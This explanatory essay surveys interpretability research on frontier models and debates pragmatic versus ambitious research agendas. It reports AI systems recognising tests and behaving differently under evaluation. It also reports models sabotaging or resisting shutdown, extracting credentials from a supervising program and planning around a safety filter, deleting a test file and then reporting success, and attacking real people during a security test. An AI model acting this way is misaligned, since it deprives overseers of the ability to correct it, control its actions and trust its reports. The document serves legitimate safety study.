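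Researchers also can't conclude much from a word's absence from the J-lens. When Claude had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, although the model must have been tracking the length. When it was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in the text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could likewise become so well practised that it doesn't show up in the lens.

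## Safety investigations that began with a behaviour and used simple methods

The J-lens researchers started from a theory of consciousness and looked for something in the model that fitted it. Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also started from a worrying behaviour in a large commercial model and studied the model only as far as they needed to explain it. None of the three investigations below involved tracing a circuit.

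### A perfect score on 100 temptations

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios meant to elicit unethical behaviour. In one, the model plays an AI assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

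But in over 80% of its replies, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document published with the model, models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. So Sonnet 4.5 might have earned its perfect score because it behaves well in general, or only because it recognised the test. Discarding the replies that mentioned a test wouldn't show which, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

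Anthropic therefore looked for directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then compared an early version of the model with the final one to see which features had become more active on the test scenarios. Several of the ten features whose activity increased most were about fake or fictional material. Anthropic chose four features from this comparison, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety", and found six more by less systematic means.

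The other four directions needed no autoencoder. Anthropic ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If $h$ is the residual stream at a given layer, then

$$v = h(\text{fictional}) - h(\text{real}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $h'$ is the altered stream and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Subtracting $v$ at every token should push the model towards treating its situation as real. Another pair of sentences contrasted an AI in a simulated test with an AI talking to a user.

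Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The model misbehaved in 0–5% of scenarios with most of the directions, and in 8–9% with the most effective.

### Whether 8% is the real rate

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model behave badly, Anthropic subtracted ten random features from the autoencoder's dictionary at the same strength as the chosen ones. Mentions of testing fell less than they had with the chosen features, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the chosen features matter, but weaker evidence about the directions from sentence pairs, because Anthropic hadn't matched the strengths of those directions to those of the random features.

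With the "testing" direction subtracted, the model in the leaking scenario did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. Without steering, it had refused and had not mentioned a test, so unspoken recognition that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves in such scenarios. Anthropic concedes that the steering may just have impaired its reasoning.

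The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is the worst result from 14 directions, at strengths that Anthropic had tuned by hand to produce large effects without garbling the text, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model actually misbehaves. Even for that one direction, 8 or 9 failures in 100 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The effect also depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the altered model misbehaved once or a few times, and in scenarios about financial crime it never did.

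The directions may also represent more than recognition of a test. Anthropic thought it unlikely that they partly encode ethical behaviour, because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. But suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature might make the model less suspicious in general, and so more likely to go along with a manipulative email, even if recognising a test played no part. Suppressing this feature had some of the worst effects when an AI auditor tested the model in longer conversations. The model mostly failed by complying with harmful requests rather than by pursuing aims of its own, which would fit either weaker recognition of tests or less suspicion in general.

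Steering shows what happens when someone changes a direction, but the direction may do little when the model runs normally. Anthropic tested this on 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests so often that it left too few replies without a mention. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of why the model behaved well sometimes and badly at other times.

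Anthropic could learn that its tests were too favourable without a full explanation, by finding a direction whose removal caused misbehaviour when removing random ones did not. It needs more than that to support its reassuring conclusion that recognising tests can't account for all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Anthropic points out that even in the worst case Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4. But if removing the direction removed only some of the recognition, the rest could still have been reducing misbehaviour.

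A fairer trial of the method would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that makes such a trial possible, because it trained models to act differently during evaluation.

### Test recognition in later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on newer models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, where one direction moderately increased misbehaviour and the others had much smaller effects. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used better controls. It also made these from sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", so they differed from the test-related directions mainly in meaning. Suppressing the test-related directions again led to moderately more misbehaviour, mostly helping people who wanted to misuse the model, but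 the rate was still lower than for unaltered versions of two earlier models.

Anthropic also tried to measure how often the model recognised a test without saying so. Using an activation verbalizer, it found some recognition of a test, usually unspoken, in about 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, compared with 0.3% of about 2,700 turns of real coding work by Anthropic's staff. However, a probe for the same thing agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 7.6% estimate depends a lot on the method used.

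Anthropic reported 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. These are the shares of whole audit transcripts in which an AI judge linked internal signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated to a specific choice the model made, so they can't be compared with the 7.6%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. The 43% doesn't show how much worse the model would have behaved without it, which the steering on Sonnet 4.5 tried to estimate.

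The trend goes beyond one company's measurements. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI developers, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals so they can run this kind of steering themselves. At present they have to rely on the developer to do it and report the result.

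A model that thinks it is in a test doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

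The scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 tested whether a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. In the cybersecurity test, the danger was that a model would behave badly because it thought nobody could get hurt. Suppressing the same concept might therefore expose bad behaviour in the first case and prevent it in the second. Researchers have to measure the effect separately for each kind of situation, even if they are sure what the direction represents.

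### Why Gemini avoided being shut down

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. One possible explanation is that such models have a drive to survive.

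In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, then changed the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed as that reasoning implied. The team didn't use the model's activations.

In its version of the experiment, the user tells Gemini to keep running a command that supplies maths problems, and to submit all the answers at the end. When Gemini asks for the third problem, it learns that running the command again will shut it down. If it obeys, it never gets to submit its answers. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's very next step was to run the command:

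| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown may come and that Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| The user adds that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but Gemini also learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

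The other 93% of runs may not all have involved sabotage, because Gemini also failed if it saved its answers first or submitted them early. But in some runs, even after a warning, it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it wrote beforehand that it needed to finish the maths task, or at least not lose its work. In 89% of those failures, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to why it acts, as the Mythos 5 incident shows, so the later versions of the experiment were essential. If Gemini resisted because its instructions conflicted, it should comply once the user said which instruction took priority, or once the conflict was removed. It complied in both cases. Telling Gemini that a newer model would replace it should have made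 a drive to survive more visible, but it made no difference.

The conflict may not explain the whole rise from 84% to 100%. The new instructions also told Gemini to keep running the command, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier "failures" were therefore mistaken attempts to comply. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team says that resistance could return in a different setting or a larger sample.

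In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the team had explained away the worrying part of the behaviour. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off, the reader said, and Gemini had evidently reasoned this way about its maths problems. It stopped trying to avoid shutdown only because it gave more weight to an explicit order, and nobody can write such an order for every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that trying to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency. The reader thought the behaviour was worrying even without one, because the same reasoning would apply to more tasks as models became better at planning.

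They mostly agree about what Gemini did. The investigators had to identify the conflict correctly to fix the behaviour in this setting, and they succeeded. Predicting how a more capable model will behave in an unfamiliar setting also requires knowing how strongly it pursues unfinished tasks, which the experiment didn't measure.

The explanation also fits some models better than others. The DeepMind team's clarified instructions stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting shutdown in 500 runs each. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% of runs when Palisade used stricter instructions. Palisade thinks ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. In the DeepMind team's own setting, Palisade's wording worked less well than the team's.

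*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Ambiguity alone doesn't obviously explain this difference. But the setting is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for survival, because a few words or their position can affect the results so much.

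### A feature for risky code that worked both ways

In the Gemini case, an explanation in ordinary language led to an effective fix. Anthropic had an equally clear label for a feature in Claude Mythos Preview, but the label didn't indicate what changing the feature's strength would do.

A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it didn't have the signing credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

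Suppressing this feature and strengthening it both made the model search less for credentials. When Anthropic suppressed it, the model didn't consider looking in the protected places and went about the task in ordinary ways. When Anthropic strengthened it, the model searched less because it now often declared the task unsafe and refused. These results contradict two reasonable guesses about the feature. If it drove the model towards risky actions, strengthening it should have made the search more likely, and if it worked as an alarm, suppressing it should have made the model more reckless.

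Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Some invented numbers show how this could make the search rarer both when the feature is suppressed and when it is strengthened. Suppose the search normally comes up as an option in 80% of runs and the model carries it out in 70% of those, so it searches in 56% of all runs. With the feature suppressed, the search comes up in only 10% of runs and the model carries it out in 90% of those, so it searches in 9% of all runs. With the feature strengthened, the search comes up in 95% of runs, but the model carries it out in only 10% of those, so it searches in 9.5% of all runs.

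In this picture, misbehaviour rises and then falls as the feature gets stronger, so the effect of a small change depends on how strong the feature already is. In some other scenarios, Anthropic found that moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering led to refusals. An engineer who had tested the feature only on the credentials episode might have concluded that strengthening it made the model safer, and could have made the model behave worse in other scenarios.

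The ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code feature were all unpleasant, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". This gives some support to the idea that the feature includes disapproval. But the similarity was slight (the closest had a cosine of 0.13), and Anthropic didn't trace how the feature leads to a refusal.

The labels on the emotion directions were just as misleading about the directions' effects. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and had the model continue each one from just before that point. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while "frustration" and "paranoia" made them less likely. When steered towards calm, the model also spent less time thinking before it acted. Even without steering, pleasant emotions tended to be more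 active shortly before a destructive action.

It is also hard to infer a model's attitude from its active features. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. The features may therefore have represented getting round a check without any judgement that this was wrong. Anthropic says in its system card for the later Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. This claim deserves the same caution, because a feature for rule-breaking could be active whether or not the model regards its own action as breaking the rules.

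Anthropic had little success using features to explain why some of these behaviours became more common during post-training. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activity was hard to interpret by itself. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes worked better, turning up examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

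### What the tools owed to earlier research

The DeepMind team explained Gemini's behaviour without using anything from the science of neural networks. The model writes out its reasoning, and the team could run the setting thousands of times. The team tried the simplest method first and has since adopted this as a general policy.

Anthropic relied much more on earlier research. Its steering depends on the weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers had developed and tested for years without this use in mind. Sparse autoencoders were less essential to the steering, because the directions from sentence pairs also changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Anthropic used only such directions to suppress test recognition in Mythos Preview. The autoencoder mainly helped to pick out features that had grown during training.

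During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a feature for something like deception was unusually active, and had people read the most worrying ones. In one, the model was searching the computer for the criteria it would be scored on. When features are used this way, their labels only have to lead someone to the right transcript. A bad label wastes the reader's time, which does much less harm than steering a model in the wrong direction.

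This kind of warning can also fail to appear. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file although it had been told not to modify any, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to how someone would grade the work on about a tenth of the tokens, though the model never wrote about grading. The dictionary had no active feature for this, and Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned one. The same gap could affect a reassuring result from Sonnet 4.5, in which no features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed during training. Anthropic warned at the time that this result didn't rule out strategic deception.

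## How three laboratories weigh basic science against present safety needs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind learned useful things about Claude and Gemini while understanding very little of how either model works. If partial understanding is usually enough, researchers who care about safety could stop trying to explain whole networks and spend their time on investigations like these. DeepMind's interpretability team made this change in 2025, and Anthropic's largely did so in 2026. Leo Gao of OpenAI has defended the goal of explaining whole networks.

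In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still supported the older goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described a tool that would work like a brain scan. Developers would run it on a finished model to find out whether the model tended to lie or seek power, then fix what they found. He would bet strongly that researchers could build such a tool within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, so he urged other companies and universities to put more people on the problem and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

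If both of Amodei's estimates are right, powerful AI will arrive before the scanner is finished. Researchers can try to finish it sooner, as he proposed, or look for the most useful work they can do without it.

### DeepMind's case for starting from tasks

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explain why their team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks problems whose solutions would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

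The team had expected more from ambitious work, including its own. Features seem to overlap across layers as well as within them, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave a large, persistent error. Larger dictionaries capture new concepts that used to be in the error, so it isn't just noise. Changes in how people use models have also made them harder to explain. An AI agent may write thousands of words of reasoning and call outside tools, with some randomness in every token, and an explanation of one prediction covers very little of that.

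The team's reasoning rests on its view that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Researchers have succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. If this view is right, the first bit of understanding takes fairly little effort and each further bit takes more. The Alignment Research Center's partly explained 432-parameter network fits this pattern.

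The team's procedure starts with a goal that would matter for AGI, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. The researcher then finds a proxy task, which here would be suppressing that behaviour in a current model that shows it. The researcher judges a proxy by whether success on it would be convincing evidence of progress toward the goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score yet be useless against strategic deception.

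A proxy task can also test understanding. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Testing this prediction counts as a task even if nobody wants the result for its own sake.

Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, spending a few days on prompts, the model's written reasoning, steering and probes before building anything elaborate. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. It points to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a direction derived from one pair of sentences was best at suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested, despite the years researchers had spent on sparse autoencoders.

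The team also presents that work as a case where a safety test broke and interpretability researchers fixed it. This overstates the result, because the steering didn't show how often the unaltered model would misbehave. The team's argument relies heavily on case studies like this one. Nanda's talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also begins with the case studies that influenced him. A few successes chosen afterwards can't show how often the approach fails.

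### Two weeks for curiosity

The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks, after which they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once and should otherwise move on. In one successful case, researchers exploring a sparse autoencoder found features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named person or thing. They could then check the finding by steering with these features and seeing whether the model switched between answering and saying "I don't know".

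Google DeepMind's team recommends studying settings that resemble future AI systems. It holds work on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours to a higher standard, because their quirks may not generalise. The drawback of this rule is that researchers used these small networks to discover that ablation scores can mislead and that two false or incomplete explanations can both look finished. They could settle those questions only because the networks were small enough to check.

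The team accepts that basic science may well have "heavier tails", meaning that most curiosity-driven projects lead nowhere but a few are extremely valuable. The average value of such projects would then depend on those few, and a two-week limit might end them too early. Team members disagree about how much weight to give this argument. The team argues that researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than is ideal because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something pragmatic. But it gives no figures for how many people do each kind of work, and it finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

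### Gao's case for understanding

Gao gave his own opinion, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team. He thinks experiments on a model's outputs are like debugging a program with print statements, and that a mechanistic understanding would be like using a debugger. Each print statement reports one value as the program runs, so finding a bug takes many attempts, and the scattered clues can mislead programmers. With a debugger, they can stop the program and inspect everything in it, and they often discover at once that they were making several wrong assumptions.

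DeepMind's study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown was print-statement debugging, and it found a fix that worked in that setting. The "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence for Gao's view, because its clear label was misleading about what changing the feature's strength would do.

His second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If you understand why a safety method works, you have a better chance of telling whether it will work on the next model, or at least of noticing before it fails. Otherwise, you are like someone who fixes a program by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. He adds that many pragmatic methods will certainly break eventually, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

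Mechanistic findings don't always carry over either. Researchers who had worked out the circular algorithm in small networks would have guessed wrongly about how Llama adds months. However, researchers who knew about induction heads from earlier work recognised them in GPT-2. DeepMind's team doubts that anyone can tell in advance which findings will last, though it suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant across several network designs, such as superposition. Cammarata's work on neurons has since made even superposition a less safe example.

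Gao's third argument answers the complaint that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. He replies that full understanding has no exact definition, but companies have made very rapid progress towards AGI without one. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers use weaker tests and should move to stricter ones as their methods improve. He sees the obstacle as social. People avoid stricter tests because they may work hard for a result that looks no more impressive than an older paper's. He wants the field to give much more credit for rigour.

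His own example is the weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits are far smaller than the one in GPT-2 and pass a stricter ablation test. He hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and expects researchers to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

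DeepMind's team would judge this work by what people can do with it, a view it drew from its own research on sparse autoencoders. A strict causal test is a better measure than reconstruction error because it at least checks whether an explanation fits the network's computation. But researchers could spend years making a circuit smaller and more exact without helping anyone decide whether to release a model.

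### What a person could know about a whole model

A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would let anybody do. The commenter thinks it is unattainable if it means that a person could answer any question about the model, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than anyone can hold in their head.

To be sure of the answer to even one question about a model, a person would need more than the relevant details, because they would have to show that nothing else in the model overturns it. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 would have surprised anyone who knew only about the name movers.

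The person could settle for an answer that is much more reliable than any that pragmatic methods give. The reader used to be more optimistic about getting one, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that counteract other heads make it hard in practice. The reader also sees little reason to call such a modest aim "ambitious".

The Alignment Research Center proposes letting an algorithm read the explanation. This might avoid the first two difficulties, but it would not give a person the kind of understanding Gao describes. Another reader, a mathematician, suggested that a model might have a good explanation for each small region of its inputs but none that covers them all. An auditor would then need the explanation for the region where the dangerous behaviour occurs, and might not know which region that is.

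The reader who made the main objection still wants most of the projects Gao supports to continue, because they seem more likely to apply to future models very different from today's. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what ambitious researchers can promise and how many people should join them.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed over the previous year. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks, which it hoped to reach by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical priorities are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

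Part of the reason is that there is now more behaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the situation influenced its decision. Developers also have to give the public a clear account of what went wrong.

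The other pressing reason is that people rely on models' written reasoning to monitor them, and anyone who reads only the output will miss more as more of the reasoning happens inside the network. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

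This makes interpretability more urgent, but it also weakens part of DeepMind's case. In the Gemini investigation, researchers found the correct explanation almost immediately with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. If a future model resists shutdown without writing down why, researchers will have to start elsewhere, probably with the activations. The tools for that can't yet be relied on heavily, as the weak agreement between Anthropic's verbalizer and its probe showed. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 looks very hard to meet.

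Anthropic still does basic science in two areas. One is model cognition, which the team now studies "at different levels of abstraction" instead of always working up from the smallest components. The J-lens work is an example. The other is generalisation, or how training on one set of examples changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The team wants to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment. This is a practical need, but it may take a long time to meet, since features did little to help explain how Mythos Preview changed during training.

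Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests that poor concepts may be slowing research of this kind. He argues that good science often needs the right language first, and that the current language for describing language models probably isn't right. He proposes describing their behaviour in terms of cognitive patterns, computations inside an AI that influence its actions in particular contexts. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish in the middle of its view. Patterns gain or lose influence during training, so these concepts should match the way training works. Betley wants concepts to come first, but he judges them by whether they help people understand, predict and align models, a standard that a pragmatic researcher could accept.

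### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how DeepMind's team chooses its projects. In the comments on its post, he argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to foresee how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. He thinks people who keep asking about impact steer themselves away from such discoveries.

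Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He also complained that Ngo was assuming, without saying so, that incremental work can't substantially reduce the risk from AI, when many people think it can.

Ngo then clarified his position by distinguishing engineering, which tries to make models safer with whatever works, from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, he said, we will know in advance that a safety method works. Engineering might also reduce the risk, but we would be relying on luck, and engineering could also do harm. Mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him, so a shift by its researchers toward engineering would matter more to him than to most people. Shah answered that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what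 most people call science.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence by themselves, because they are famous for succeeding. A comparison of the two strategies would also have to count the curious people who found nothing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, lists better examples closer to the subject, in which interpretability led to better AI systems. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that beat the existing record. Later, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer.

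These examples support Ngo's claim that understanding can have uses nobody planned, but those uses made AI systems more capable, which may be a drawback for someone worried about AI advancing too quickly. Another reader raised a similar point with Ngo, asking whether open-ended curiosity had caused much of the present danger by driving AI research. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside when it began to pursue measurable scores with deep learning. He conceded that such an explanation is easy to construct in hindsight.

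The most successful group in Google DeepMind's own examples doesn't follow DeepMind's advice very closely. Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which steered Sonnet 4.5, had five people in December 2025. DeepMind's team says the group picks an interesting question and tries things until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. Nanda and his colleagues consider the group unusually good at exploration and doubt that most researchers could copy it. They may be right, but the example suggests that the time limits matter less than starting from a striking behaviour in a current model.

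### Two objections from opposite sides

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks DeepMind's team should have changed course long ago. He had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems he published in 2021. He wrote in the comments that the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and blamed the community's "genius worship", meaning its deference to Chris Olah. In a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, he argued that a network is a complex system, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour nobody should expect to reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model may take up a terabyte of storage, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to omit nearly all of it. He would rather study models from the top down, for example by finding and adjusting the broad patterns of activity that go with honesty.

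Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence for Hendrycks's view, because it used directions derived from sentence pairs, which are the kind of tool he recommends. His argument about size is also sound if the aim is to explain everything a model does. It is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, such as how a small circuit closes a quotation in Python. Top-down methods also have problems. Early truth probes looked for the kind of broad pattern he has in mind, and several turned out to track negation or obedience to instructions.

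Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes nearly the reverse complaint. He thinks pragmatic researchers still do the extra work of looking inside a model, but have to compete on the same metric with people who skip it. They will therefore drop a project that loses to a simple baseline, even if it teaches everyone something about the model, and continue one that improves the metric without teaching anyone anything. Although they mean to pursue both understanding and usefulness, they eventually judge everything by the metric. He would prefer people to commit to one goal or the other.

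DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they performed worse than ordinary probes. But the team kept using them to explore puzzling behaviour, which suggests that this comparison didn't decide everything.

Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which he thinks fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool because it can invent details. Both faults are real, but researchers can still test predictions based on its descriptions. If pragmatic teams mostly chose tasks that score explanations on whether they predict something new, a better score would usually mean better understanding. The risk of improving a score without understanding more is greatest when a higher score is the task's only goal.

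Researchers who put understanding first can also fool themselves, as they did for years about neuron 4e:55.

### The open questions, and who would answer them first

Sharkey, Nanda and Lindsey have reached different conclusions, but in January 2025 they agreed on the field's open questions. With more than twenty other researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, they helped to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the field's most widely shared list of unsolved problems.

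The list begins with methods for reverse-engineering a network. Researchers have to divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check that the descriptions are right. Sharkey and colleagues find serious problems at every step. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, divide up activations, but the mechanism that produces those activations is in the weights. Researchers who instead start from a concept, such as truth, and train a probe for it risk finding something that only correlates with the concept. To use any of these methods on large models, researchers also have to automate them.

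Other problems concern the applications of interpretability. Researchers would like to monitor models for dangerous reasoning, change their behaviour precisely, predict what they will do in new situations, and learn things from them that people don't know. The remaining problems are social, such as how regulators could use interpretability and how to stop companies from overstating what it shows.

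The plans of the three camps imply different orders for these problems:

| Open problem | Gao | Google DeepMind | Anthropic since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a network into parts | Comes first | One bet among several | No longer the main focus |
| Checking an explanation | Stricter and stricter tests of circuits | New predictions and proxy tasks | Investigations of real incidents, among other things |
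| Monitoring models and explaining bad behaviour | Easier once researchers understand the model | Comes first, with the simplest method that works | Comes first, with more emphasis on activations |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | A reason to seek full understanding | Worth studying through specific tasks | Basic science that the team has kept |

Sharkey would start with the first row by splitting up the weights, which is slow work that might not produce useful results for years.

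Whether anyone should wait that long depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that AGI is two to five years away, counting from December 2025. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years in any case, because it thinks researchers learn faster when they can check their progress often. Suppose that a year of pragmatic work is worth one unit of safety whenever AGI arrives. Suppose also that a year of ambitious work has a probability $q$ of leading to success, which is worth $B$ units, but comes too late with probability $p$. Ambitious work is then better on average if

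$$B > \frac{1}{q(1-p)}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and an even chance of being too late, success has to be worth more than 20 units. If the chance of being too late is 90%, success has to be worth more than 100. Nobody knows any of these numbers. Two people who agree on the value of full understanding can still disagree about whether to pursue it if they expect AGI at different times.

AI systems that do research could change the calculation. One commenter on Gao's post thinks an agenda should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. If AI agents could do those ten years of work in two, $p$ would fall, and if it fell close to zero, success would need to be worth only about 10 units. Goodfire already uses agents to test and describe neurons, and an internal OpenAI model has refuted one of the Alignment Research Center's conjectures.

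The value of pragmatic work may not stay at one unit either. A method that depends on models writing down their reasoning will be worth less if they stop doing so. Another commenter imagined the worst case, in which an AI encrypts its thoughts and passes every test people can devise. Probes and verbalizers might fail too, since both look for patterns like those researchers have already found in other models. Gao's argument for a debugger is strongest in that situation, but researchers would also have the least time to build one then.
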